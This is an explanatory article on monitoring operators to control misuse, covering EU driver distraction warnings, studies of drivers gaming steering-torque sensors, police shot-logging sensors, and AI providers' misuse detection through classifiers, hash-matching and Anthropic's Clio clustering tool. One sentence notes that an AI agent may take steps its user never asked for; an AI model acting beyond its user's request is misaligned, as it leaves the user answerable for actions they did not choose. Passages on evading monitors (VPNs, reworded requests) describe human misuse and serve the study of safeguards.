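# AI systems that monitor their own users: operator telemetry as a control on misuse

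## What operator telemetry is and where it is in use

Operator telemetry is data that a system records about how its operator uses it. In engineering, telemetry more usually means readings about a machine's condition, such as engine temperature or battery charge. The operator is the person or organisation using the system, such as a driver, a soldier or police officer, someone typing to a chatbot, or a developer whose software calls an AI model over the internet. The data may stay on the device or go to someone else.

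People who set up such monitoring generally want it to control misuse. Misuse is use that breaks the law or the system's rules, or that neglects a duty the system leaves to the operator. The definition includes neglect mainly because of cars. A driver whose car helps with steering must still watch the road, and a driver who stops watching has misused the car even if nothing happens.

Operator telemetry is used in road vehicles, AI model services and weapons, and AI plays a different part in each. In a car, software infers from camera images where the driver is looking. In a model service, the product itself is AI, and the provider adds classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as harmless or suspect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers on what users type and on the model's replies. A police pistol is not an AI system, but the software in its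 sensor has to distinguish shots from other jolts. Many tools of this kind use machine learning to do so, according to *Law Enforcement Tools to Detect, Document, and Communicate Use of Service Weapons* (Shute and Mecray, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Justice.

### A car, an account and a pistol

Since 7 July 2026, the EU has required all new cars and vans to have an advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW), as the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) explains. A camera in the cabin follows the driver's gaze. If a driver doing 80 km/h looks down at a phone in the lap, after about three and a half seconds a light comes on with a sound or vibration. The warning may grow stronger, and it stops when the driver looks up. Nobody outside the car learns of it. The technical rules in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)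 2023/...* (2023) forbid the software from identifying the driver. The direction of the driver's gaze triggers the warning, so the software does not need to detect phones, and a long look at the heating controls can also set it off.

The example from the model services is an account closure that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later called an error. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, follows a security researcher who posts as log4j. On 23 October 2026 the researcher announced that OpenAI had closed their account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher also lost about 500 dollars of credit. They had been using OpenAI's tools to reverse-engineer their own Samsung television, that is, to work out from the finished product how its software runs. Eleven days later OpenAI restored the account and apologised. Puri (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic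 AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, reported that both companies' coding tools had restricted some reverse-engineering work, and that OpenAI called its own blocks accidental.

Other account closures do reach the people they are meant for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes fraudsters who ran a network of fake dating apps and a Russian-speaking espionage group that broke into government mailboxes. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators review suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. Most bans cannot involve this much investigation, since Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. That total is also not a count of dangerous people, because the rules Anthropic enforces include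 one on the regions where it offers its services.

In Utah, some police officers carry Glock pistols with a small device called ShotDot in the hollow at the back of the grip. When an officer fires, the device registers the recoil and automatically stores the time to the thousandth of a second. Someone at the agency later collects the data with a wireless reader, and software puts the shots of several officers into one sequence. The police magazine American Cop, whose reviewer discloses long-standing ties to people at the company, mentions a shooting by a multi-agency team without body cameras in which the device confirmed who had fired and when. According to *Utah first to test technology that logs every shot fired by police*, from the Utah broadcaster KSL, investigators used to depend on shell casings, the rounds left in the magazine and the officers' memories. KSL also reported before the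 first deployments that the data would reach a database immediately. That looks like an overstatement, because American Cop describes collection by hand, and Shute and Mecray knew of no sensor inside a weapon that could alert dispatchers or other officers in real time.

### Misuse, honest error and faults

A reading that suggests misuse can have an innocent explanation. The operator may have made an honest mistake, or the system or its monitoring may be faulty.

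An officer may tell investigators that they fired three shots when the pistol's log holds five. The officer may be lying or may have miscounted, which is easy to do under fire, or the log may be wrong. Johnston wrote in *Utah police officers plan to use bullet-tracking technology* that the device can distinguish a shot from a disturbance such as a dropped gun. But American Cop reports a few phantom shots from training, where instructors had worked the slide by hand hard enough to trip the sensor, though no known cases during a real incident. The log shows five shots whichever explanation is true, so investigators need other evidence, such as the spacing of the shots or the casings on the ground, to choose between them.

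An AI agent may take a step that its user never asked for, and the provider's usage records may look the same as if the user had ordered it.

Designers can build systems that distinguish some faults from user behaviour. The EU rules require a failure signal as well as the distraction warning, and it must come on if, for instance, no light reaches the sensor. This lets a driver tell whether the system has detected distraction or the camera is covered.

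The reason for a user's behavior matters more for some responses than for others. A car that monitors its driver does not have to establish why the driver looked down, because a beep is the right response whether the driver is careless or reckless. An AI provider about to close an account has more need to know the reason. Requests for help reverse engineering a device's software could come from someone breaking into other people's systems or from someone examining their own television, and closing the account treats both the same way.

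Telemetry is normally tied to a device or an account, so the operator's identity has to be inferred. Anthropic describes an attacker who stole an API key, the password-like code a customer's software uses to identify itself to a model provider, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. That usage nominally belonged to the key's owner. Similarly, a shot log identifies a pistol, but the agency has to know who was carrying it.

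Three terms help describe how well an alarm works. A false positive is an alarm on legitimate use, as with the television. The base rate is the share of all uses that are misuse, or of all users who misuse the system, whether or not an alarm is raised. Precision is the share of alarms that point to real misuse.

### Four things monitoring can do

Monitoring can correct the operator immediately, restrict access to the system, deter misuse by making discovery likely, or leave a record for later. These functions have quite different design requirements.

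Correcting an operator's behaviour requires a fast response and a way to reach the operator, but it doesn't require knowing who the operator is or storing more than a few seconds of data. Restricting access can take longer, but it requires control over what the operator is using and a reliable way to link the behaviour to the account or person to be shut out. Monitoring deters misuse only if operators know about it and believe that someone will look at the data and act on them. Keeping a record requires an accurate clock, protection against tampering and a long enough retention period (the time before the data are deleted), but speed hardly matters.

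A system built for one of these jobs can be useless for another.

| | Corrects at once | Restricts access | Deters | Leaves a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction warning in a car | Yes, within seconds | No, the car drives on | Hardly, since nobody else finds out | No, the data are gone after processing |
| Account monitoring by a model provider | In part: the model can refuse a request | Yes | Possibly, if the user has an account worth keeping | Yes, with the provider |
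| Shot sensor in a pistol | No, the bullet has left | No | Possibly, against false accounts of a shooting | Yes, this is its purpose |

Even an effective distraction warning gives a prosecutor no evidence of whether a driver was looking down before a crash, and a shot sensor does not help a police chief stop a bad shooting as it happens. The "possibly" entries are guesses about human behaviour, which the design of a device cannot settle. The Utah Legislature did not promise deterrence in its *Law Enforcement Weapons Amendments* (2021), which helps police agencies pay for shot sensors. The act's stated purpose is the investigation of shootings.

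A sensor's function depends on more than its hardware. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Sensor In Guns Tells Dispatch When Police Officers Need Backup* traces the early history of Yardarm, a company that started in 2013 with plans for a consumer gun with location tracking and a remote kill switch, which would have restricted access to the weapon. Yardarm then tried a gun sensor with police departments to tell dispatchers that an officer had drawn a weapon and needed help. By the time of Shute and Mecray's review, the company no longer sold that sensor. Its remaining product sat in the holster and switched on the officer's body camera when the gun was drawn, to create a record. These products differed mostly in who received the signal and what they could do with it, so a buyer needs to know both, as well as what the sensor can detect.

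Monitoring also changes behaviour in unintended ways. Displacement occurs when people shift their misbehaviour to something that is not monitored, as when a driver holds a phone up against the windscreen, where the EU rules do not require a distraction warning. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful behaviour because they are watched, or think they are. For example, another television owner might read about the closed account and drop a legal project.

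### Who holds the data

The data can stay on the device or go to its maker, the operator's employer or the state. They often pass from one to the next.

In the strict sense, a closed loop is a design whose data serve only the system's immediate function and do not leave it. The distraction warning is the clearest case. Article 6 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* of the European Parliament and of the Council (2019) bars third parties from its data at any time and requires the system to delete them immediately after processing. The same article also requires the car to have an event data recorder, which is not a closed loop. The recorder stores speed, braking and other readings from just before, during and just after a collision, and national authorities may obtain these data for accident research. It must not store anything that identifies the individual vehicle or its owner. The driver can silence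 the distraction warning until the next start but cannot switch off the recorder.

The regulation also applies the phrase "closed-loop system" to the crash recorder, so readers can learn little from seeing it in a specification or sales brochure. It is more useful to ask what data still exists an hour after the event and who can read it.

The maker of an AI model usually holds its telemetry, since the model runs on computers the maker owns or rents. The state may also receive some of it. Anthropic handles requests from police and governments, which may cover the content of conversations, other account records or emergency disclosures, and it passes intelligence to authorities on its own initiative where it judges that appropriate. The officer's employer holds the pistol's telemetry, and as a police agency it is also part of the state. The officer has the least say, and Utah's act funds only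 devices that the officer can neither remove nor manipulate. That restriction makes more sense for a record that may contradict the officer than for a warning meant to help them.

Because a closed loop deletes its data, no court can later order their release and no thief or curious manager can get at them, as they could with a retained record. But deletion also makes mistakes harder to check. A driver who thinks the car warns at the wrong moments has no log to show an engineer, and nobody can go back over the warnings to count how many were mistaken. A user who appeals against a closed account is better off if the provider has kept the conversations that led to the closure, because a reviewer can read them.

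Retaining monitoring data also encourages repurposing, which means using the data for something other than their original purpose. In a mild example, the legislature paid for the Utah sensors so that investigators could reconstruct shootings, but an agency can also use the round counts to tell when to replace worn parts and how much training ammunition its officers have fired. Neither use requires a new sensor or any action from the officer.

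## Monitoring a driver's attention

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to infer from gaze, head position or hands on the wheel whether a driver is attending to the road. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, point out that no car on the market can detect what its driver is thinking. Carmakers therefore measure visible signs that usually accompany attention, and which inattentive drivers the system misses depends largely on the signs they choose.

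### From camera image to warning

*Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary* (Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Commission, found that most systems that detect distraction use a camera, often an infrared one on the steering column or the rear-view mirror. Infrared light lets the camera work at night. The software locates the driver's face and estimates the direction of the head and, if the eyes are visible, of the eyes. Eye direction is the better measure, because a driver can look at a phone in their lap while barely moving their head.

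The software then works out where the driver is looking, using a map of the cabin with zones such as the windscreen, the instrument panel and the footwells. When the driver looks away from the zones that count as attentive, a timer starts. If the driver doesn't look back within a set time, the car gives a warning.

Errors can enter at each step. Sunglasses that block infrared hide the eyes, and an extreme seat position can make the reading inaccurate. Hard contact lenses and mascara may interfere with the infrared light. Many systems compensate by also measuring other things, such as the driver's steering. The map itself can cause a less obvious error, because a driver whose gaze falls on the windscreen may be looking at something in front of the glass.

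The older method uses a sensor that measures turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel. It can't detect a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it, but it does register a nudge from a knee. Mueller and colleagues filmed people driving a Tesla with such a sensor. In 52 percent of the mildest reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder began, which is roughly what the manual required. In 126 cases, drivers stopped a reminder with a knee or another part of the body. A torque sensor also doesn't track the eyes, so it can't detect that a driver who is holding the wheel properly is reading a message.

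### The EU distraction warning

All new EU cars must now have a distraction warning. The European Commission's rule defines the area that triggers a warning by measuring from a fixed point where the car's design places the driver's eyes. The area lies more than 30 degrees below that point. At 70 centimetres in front of the eyes, its upper boundary is about 40 centimetres below eye level, so the area includes the driver's lap and usually the gear lever and the lower dashboard.

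The rule leaves out the windscreen and windows, and a 10-degree margin around them. It also leaves out the roof and everything in the cabin more than 55 degrees to the driver's left or right. The system need not warn a driver who turns round to a child in the back seat, although manufacturers may choose to monitor more than the minimum.

At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn the driver once the driver's gaze has stayed in the monitored area for 3.5 seconds. From 20 km/h up to 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds to either limit in difficult conditions that they have declared in their documents. In 3.5 seconds, a car travels about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h, or about 181 metres at 130 km/h with the extra 1.5 seconds. Because the limit is longer below 50 km/h, a driver at 49 km/h can travel about 82 metres before the warning, which is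 further than a driver at 50 km/h can.

These limits are long compared with those in the research. Laxton and colleagues found that many studies treat looking away for more than about two seconds as dangerous, because crashes and near-crashes become more likely after that. But they found no agreement on a limit, and manufacturers were still trying to make their systems accurate at thresholds longer than two seconds. The EU limits probably reflect what cameras could do reliably in 2022 as much as how long a driver can safely look away.

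The rule also lets manufacturers partly decide what counts as looking up. A very short glance out of the monitored area and back must not reset the timer, but the manufacturer chooses the cutoff, which can be as low as 50 milliseconds, about the length of a flick of the eyes.

A driver can silence the warning until the next start, and the manufacturer decides whether doing so turns off only the warning or the whole system. The car may also switch the system off automatically during partial automation, when the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. This is allowed only if the automation has "an appropriate driver monitoring system" of its own, and the distraction rule does not define "appropriate".

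To approve a type of car, testers put at least one driver in the seat, with no glasses, hat, mask or beard unless the manufacturer allows them. The driver stares at a series of spots, including both knees, the lap, the glove box and the infotainment screen. The car must warn the driver within 4 seconds in the higher-speed test and 6.5 seconds in the lower-speed one, and it fails if it misses the same spot in two retests. The procedure counts only missed warnings. The rule requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms but sets no maximum. The evidence that a system works for a representative range of drivers comes from the manufacturer's documents.

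Other countries can now adopt the same model. In March 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules voted 35 to none to adopt UN Regulation 183, which is based on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) lists 20 October 2026 as the expected date of entry into force.

### What drivers did over four weeks

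Drivers may respond differently to a warning once they know its timing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined this in two studies. They lent people cars with partial automation for four weeks and filmed the drivers. Both cars were older models that monitored the driver only through torque on the steering wheel.

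Mueller and colleagues followed 14 drivers who had never used partial automation as they drove 2020 Tesla Model 3s with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. If Autopilot detected no steering input, it first showed a small icon of grey hands on a wheel, a text message and a flashing blue light. Next the hands turned red and a short tone sounded, then two tones. Finally the tone became continuous, the car slowed, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the drive (a lockout). The silent first stage could last about 15 seconds, long enough for a car at 110 km/h to travel nearly 460 metres.

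The drivers received 3,858 reminders on 1,233 trips with Autopilot, and 98 percent of the reminders ended at the silent stage. The rates per 1,000 miles in the table are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between drivers.

| Week | Silent reminders | Per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders | Per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 262 | 38 | 4.2 | 9 |
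| 2 | 866 | 284 | 17 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 328 | 8 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 331 | 9 | 1.5 | 1 |

The number of silent reminders per mile rose by about a quarter from the first week to the fourth, and the number of escalated reminders per mile fell by almost two thirds. Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned the sequence of reminders. The drivers let go of the wheel more often, but they reacted before the car made a noise.

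The drivers' behavior just before, during and just after the silent reminders fits this reading. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of this time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The shares spent on activities unrelated to driving and on looking down or over the shoulder each rose by 9 points. Once a reminder had ended, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner than in the first week. The film covers only the moments around reminders, so it cannot show how attentive the drivers were on the rest of each trip.

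Silent reminders became about 0.4 seconds shorter after the first week, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the fourth. So Mueller and colleagues are only partly right that drivers learned to respond faster. Drivers may have become quicker at satisfying the sensor in other ways, such as flicking the scroll wheels on the steering wheel, which Autopilot also accepted.

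Four of the 14 drivers had lockouts, and one of them had 12 of the 16. After five lockouts the driver tried to switch Autopilot back on, in two cases after only two seconds, so drivers may have missed the message or found it unclear. Mueller and colleagues regard lockouts as an effective deterrent for people prone to misuse. The fall from nine to one is encouraging, but one person had most of the lockouts, and the study had no comparison group driving without the threat of a lockout. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car.

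The other study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), covered 29 drivers of two 2017 Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the research, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table gives the share of highway driving time that drivers spent using their hands and eyes for something other than driving, such as a phone, the car's screen, food or grooming.

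| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

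In the first two groups, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled between the two halves of the study. This is limited evidence of growing complacency, because the later figures for these 20 drivers come from only 1.6 hours of driving with the system (last column), and the increase in the first group was not statistically significant. The third group used Pilot Assist far more, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

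The second update had also strengthened the hands-on reminder, with an icon that changed from amber to red and increasingly urgent tones. The stronger reminders did not necessarily make people more distracted, because the third group also drove more than twice as much as either of the others, and its training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas earlier groups had heard mostly about its limits. The Volvo figures support only the conclusion that many drivers do other things while partial automation is on, and that a torque sensor does not prevent this.

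### What Tesla, Ford and General Motors monitor

Tesla did not use the cabin camera for Autopilot monitoring when the IIHS and MIT study took place, but it does now. According to Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, the camera tracks the driver's eyes. If the driver looks down at a phone for too long, the car warns them and can eventually disengage the system and record a "strike". After five strikes, Tesla suspends the driver's use of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more capable paid package, which still requires supervision. Unlike the lockouts in the study, a strike has consequences beyond the current trip.

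FSD does not require hands on the wheel, although basic Autopilot does, according to Fortune (2025). The Model Y owner's manual tells drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot and describes how the car responds if the cabin camera detects one. But Electrek suggested, based on a comment by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the company was relaxing the monitoring in some situations, probably in stop-and-go traffic or at red lights. Tesla can change its thresholds with a software update, so findings about its monitoring may soon be outdated.

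In Europe, Tesla's *Article 39* page lists exemptions the company has requested from the UN rules on driver assistance. With these, FSD would stop prompting for hands on the wheel whenever the camera can monitor the driver. Tesla also wants the car to be able to start a manoeuvre on its own, regardless of the driver's detected state. UN negotiators have drafted changes that likewise combine stronger driver monitoring with more hands-off driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the monitoring but worried that the other changes might bring assistance systems too close to automated driving.

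According to Laxton and colleagues, General Motors' Super Cruise system in 2022 tracked the driver's head position and gaze but did not detect drowsiness.

Ford's system is the best documented of the three because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes in 2024 in which drivers using it hit stationary cars, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how the 2022 Mustang Mach-E monitored drivers using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation.

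In hands-free mode, the car relied on a camera to track the driver's gaze, and only the front windscreen counted as an attentive zone. The driver got a first alert after looking elsewhere for 5 seconds. Further alerts added sound and vibration, and if the driver still did not look up, the car braked to about 10 km/h or to a stop. In the mode that required hands on the wheel, the car monitored steering torque as well as gaze.

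The timer was flawed because any glance at the windscreen of at least 0.2 seconds reset it to zero. In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was travelling at about 120 km/h towards a stopped Honda. In the last five seconds he looked at the infotainment screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout, although he spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen.

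The two-second threshold in the research would not have flagged him either, because none of his glances at the screen lasted that long. Under the EU distraction rule, the outcome would depend on how long an interruption the manufacturer chose to ignore, and cars with different settings could comply. If the car ignored only interruptions of up to 50 milliseconds, the minimum, its timer would have reset each time he glanced up, and it would have given no warning. If it ignored interruptions of up to half a second, the timer would have kept running and passed the 3.5-second mark before the crash.

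The crash in Philadelphia involved a different weakness. The camera system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in the same line of sight. The NTSB concluded that the driver had probably been using her phone, and she could have used it in that position without triggering an alert.

The NTSB recommended that Ford make its new cars warn drivers when many short distractions add up, and distinguish glances at the road from glances at a phone in the same line of sight. It also asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", the reporter Shepardson wrote, and noted that one of the drivers was drunk.

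### Crash data and impairment

These crashes show how a monitoring system can fail, but not how often it succeeds, because when a driver looks up in time there is no crash to investigate. Reagan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether drivers were safer with partial automation than without it.

US crash reports cannot yet show whether monitoring drivers' attention reduces crashes. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of incidents involving partial automation, about 85 percent of the national total. The NTSB doubts that differences in performance alone explain Tesla's share. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation and described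 the safety statistics Tesla uses to promote FSD as misleading and incomplete. The EU requirement for all new cars is only five months old, so any effect on crashes has had very little time to become measurable.

Gaze is also a poor measure of fitness to drive, since a drunk driver can look straight ahead. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. Ford had designed the camera system to detect only distraction. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from irregular steering, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering.

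US law requires NHTSA to issue a rule requiring all new passenger vehicles to have technology to prevent impaired driving. By March 2026 the agency had missed the deadline, according to the NTSB. The board repeated its recommendation that new cars have passive alcohol detection, advanced driver monitoring that can prevent or limit driving when it detects alcohol impairment, or both.

### Better sensing and drivers who learn

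The Autopilot results may reflect a flaw in the sensor. Drivers learned to nudge the wheel because a nudge was enough to stop the reminder. With a camera, they would have to look up, which is much closer to what safety requires. This is a good argument for replacing torque sensors, and it is stronger because so many reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel.

The San Antonio crash shows that a camera alone is not enough. The camera tracked the driver's eyes well, but the rule Ford applied to the measurements was flawed. The driver was checking a screen and glancing up, as people do, and those glances kept the timer from triggering an alert. Nothing in the glance record suggests that he was trying to avoid one.

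Laxton and colleagues describe an alternative that researchers have proposed, in which the software keeps a buffer for each place the driver needs to check. Each buffer fills while the driver looks at that place and drains while the driver looks elsewhere. An empty buffer means the driver is inattentive. The theory has no agreed numbers, but an invented example shows the difference. Suppose the buffer for the road ahead holds two seconds, drains and refills at the same speed, and was full five seconds before the San Antonio crash. It would have run empty 2.2 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 73 metres away. At 120 km/h, that is too late to stop but perhaps not too late to brake hard or swerve. If the driver had been glancing back and forth for longer, the warning would have come earlier.

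Drivers would presumably learn the timing of a camera-based system too, since the Autopilot drivers adapted to theirs in only a few weeks. But this is harmful only if the behaviour that satisfies the system is unsafe. A driver who has learned to glance up for a fifth of a second every five seconds is still dangerous, while one who has learned to keep a road buffer from running empty has to spend a good part of the time looking at the road. Some drivers will also try to block or fool the camera, which is a separate problem.

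The learning argument is strongest against systems that allow a long interval before anything unpleasant happens. Autopilot's silent stage gave drivers such an interval, and over the weeks they used it more and increasingly avoided the tones and the lockout. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting the alerts earlier and escalating faster, which they say still needs testing. But a shorter interval would also trigger more warnings for drivers who are checking a mirror or the speedometer, and a driver tired of such warnings may switch the system off where the law allows it.

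The case for cameras is therefore stronger than the case for any particular timer. It is plausible that drivers will adapt to gaze monitoring in the same way, but this is an extrapolation, because both four-week studies tested torque sensors. Testing it would require following drivers for months in cars that monitor gaze, with different rules for short glances, and recording how much they watch the road throughout each trip, not just around warnings.

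## Detecting misuse of an AI model from its usage records

A company that runs an AI model receives each request as text, images or code, which is more direct evidence than a carmaker has when it infers a driver's attention from the direction of their eyes. But nobody can read all the requests; *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Anthropic staff, puts the traffic at millions of messages a day. Many requests from people with bad intentions could also have come from a lawful user.

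Providers run several checks on the same traffic. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists, user reports and staff review. Google describes its monitoring only as a mix of automated systems and human review. Neither description gives the order in which the checks run or the scores that trigger them.

### One request, several checks

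Suppose someone opens a free chatbot account, uploads a photo of a garden shed and asks for thirty search keywords to help sell sheds like it. This hypothetical request resembles a real case at Anthropic.

The provider starts with the account data: an email address or phone number, the network address the user connects from and, on a paid plan, a payment card. Before the user sends a prompt, these can reveal that the user is in a country the provider doesn't serve, or that a banned user has used the same card. But a network address is easy to disguise. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and that Russian operators got in through VPNs, which route a user's traffic through another country. The shed seller's account is new and free, so the account data reveal little.

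The photograph goes through hash-matching. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded file, and the provider compares it with a list of hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Tools such as Meta's PDQ, which OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists for developers, produce hashes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. OpenAI checks uploads against images its child-safety team has flagged and a library from Thorn, a child-protection non-profit. A match is strong evidence and can expose an abuser whose account data look ordinary, but the check cannot recognise an image missing from the list.

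Classifiers cover some of that gap. OpenAI runs one from Thorn on uploads to find uncatalogued abuse images, and providers run others on text. A classifier estimates how likely something is to break the rules, so it can recognise a new image or a newly worded request, but it makes more mistakes than a search for copies. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, probably because a CV is full of personal details and the rules ban tracking people. The classifiers also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic prohibits. The shed request correctly passes, since it breaks no rule.

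Because one score is weak evidence, providers also look at an account's history. OpenAI considers past violations when it decides on a penalty, and Google may restrict an account after repeated ones. History also helps with detection. The classifiers flagged 31 percent of one group of conversations, which Anthropic's software had labelled as unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. If each such conversation had an independent 31 percent chance of being flagged, a user who held five would have an 84 percent chance of at least one flag. The true figure is probably lower, because a user who finds wording that the classifier misses is likely to use it again.

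An account's history can also reveal a suspicious sequence of requests. Someone might ask who works in a company's accounts department, then how the company formats its email addresses, then request a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. Each request is ordinary, but together they look like preparation for fraud. OpenAI (2025) said it focuses on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". The shed seller has made only one request, so there is no pattern to find.

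The provider can see the problem only by comparing accounts. It might find, for example, that 400 other new accounts asked for keywords about sheds in the same week. In the real case, Tamkin and colleagues found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them to abuse the service, and removed them.

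People had to make that decision because many similar requests can have an innocent cause, such as a marketing teacher giving a large class the same exercise. A reviewer can look for signs of such a cause, which a similarity score leaves out. But human review is slow, and it lets a stranger read what the user may have thought was private. Anthropic's policy at the time of the paper was to take no automatic action based on grouping alone.

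### Child-safety reports

In the US, providers send child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and passes them to law enforcement. Anthropic (2026) counts 15,079 such reports for January to June 2026, and its child-safety figures give some idea of how much hash-matching and classifiers each contribute.

| Origin of the report | Reports | Share of the total |
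|---|---|---|
| Match with a known image | 12,614 | 83.7% |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 | 13.4% |
| Other, such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1.3% |
| Difference between the total and its parts | 254 | 1.7% |

The three published parts add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. It could come from a missing category, a simple error or follow-up reports. OpenAI includes follow-up reports in its own count and may file several reports about one user or one image, but Anthropic does not say whether it does the same.

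The figures are also hard to compare with earlier ones because the unit changed. For July to December 2025, Anthropic (2026) gave a total of 5,005 "pieces of content". The newer figure is a count of reports, and one report may cover several images. It is therefore unclear how much of the apparent tripling in half a year is real.

Hash-matching should find most copies of the images on its list, while the classifier finds an unknown fraction of everything else, so the large share from hash-matching does not mean that most abuse material on the service consists of known images. If the classifier missed half of the new images, for example, their real number would be twice what the table suggests. The detection that Anthropic describes covers what users upload, and only on the services it runs itself.

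### How Clio groups conversations

A tool called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", found the keyword accounts. Anthropic described it in 2024 as a way to learn how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations.

A Claude model first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, while leaving out private details. For the shed seller, the answer might be "suggest search keywords for selling garden sheds". A second model converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.

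Clio then sorts the embeddings into groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of provisional centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and reassigns the embeddings, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. Next, a model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short summary for it. Clio also arranges the groups in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

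Clio groups conversations by meaning, so rewording a request does not hide it. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the abusive networks used formats that a simple search for matching text would have missed. They also estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

In an accuracy test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 percent in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This is a good result, but artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, in which people change the subject or ask for several things at once.

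Four measures protect privacy when Anthropic uses Clio for research. The model omits private details from both its answers and the group summaries. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final output. These safeguards do not mathematically guarantee privacy, and the check was small compared with the traffic.

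The version of Clio that looks for misuse drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, because the safety team wants to find small groups such as a ring of five abusive accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can link this version's results back to individual accounts. A small number of authorised people see those results, and designated reviewers may then read the flagged conversations. Staff therefore still read some users' conversations for safety work, though Clio narrows down which ones.

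Besides the keyword accounts, Clio found many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and a few that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic also uses Clio when staff do not know what to look for, as it did after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer and in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

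Clio can also check the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5, then compared each group's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, out of a maximum of 1. The groups where the two disagreed pointed to errors, including the CVs and the translations. But this check assumes that the model's ratings are correct, so it would miss mistakes that the model and the classifiers share. Agreement between group averages can also hide a lot of disagreement about individual conversations.

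Clio's main weakness is in detecting rare misuse. One person who asks for help with a uniquely dangerous project does not form a group, so Clio is not useful for finding them. The classifiers that score each message, and whoever reviews their alarms, have to find that person instead.

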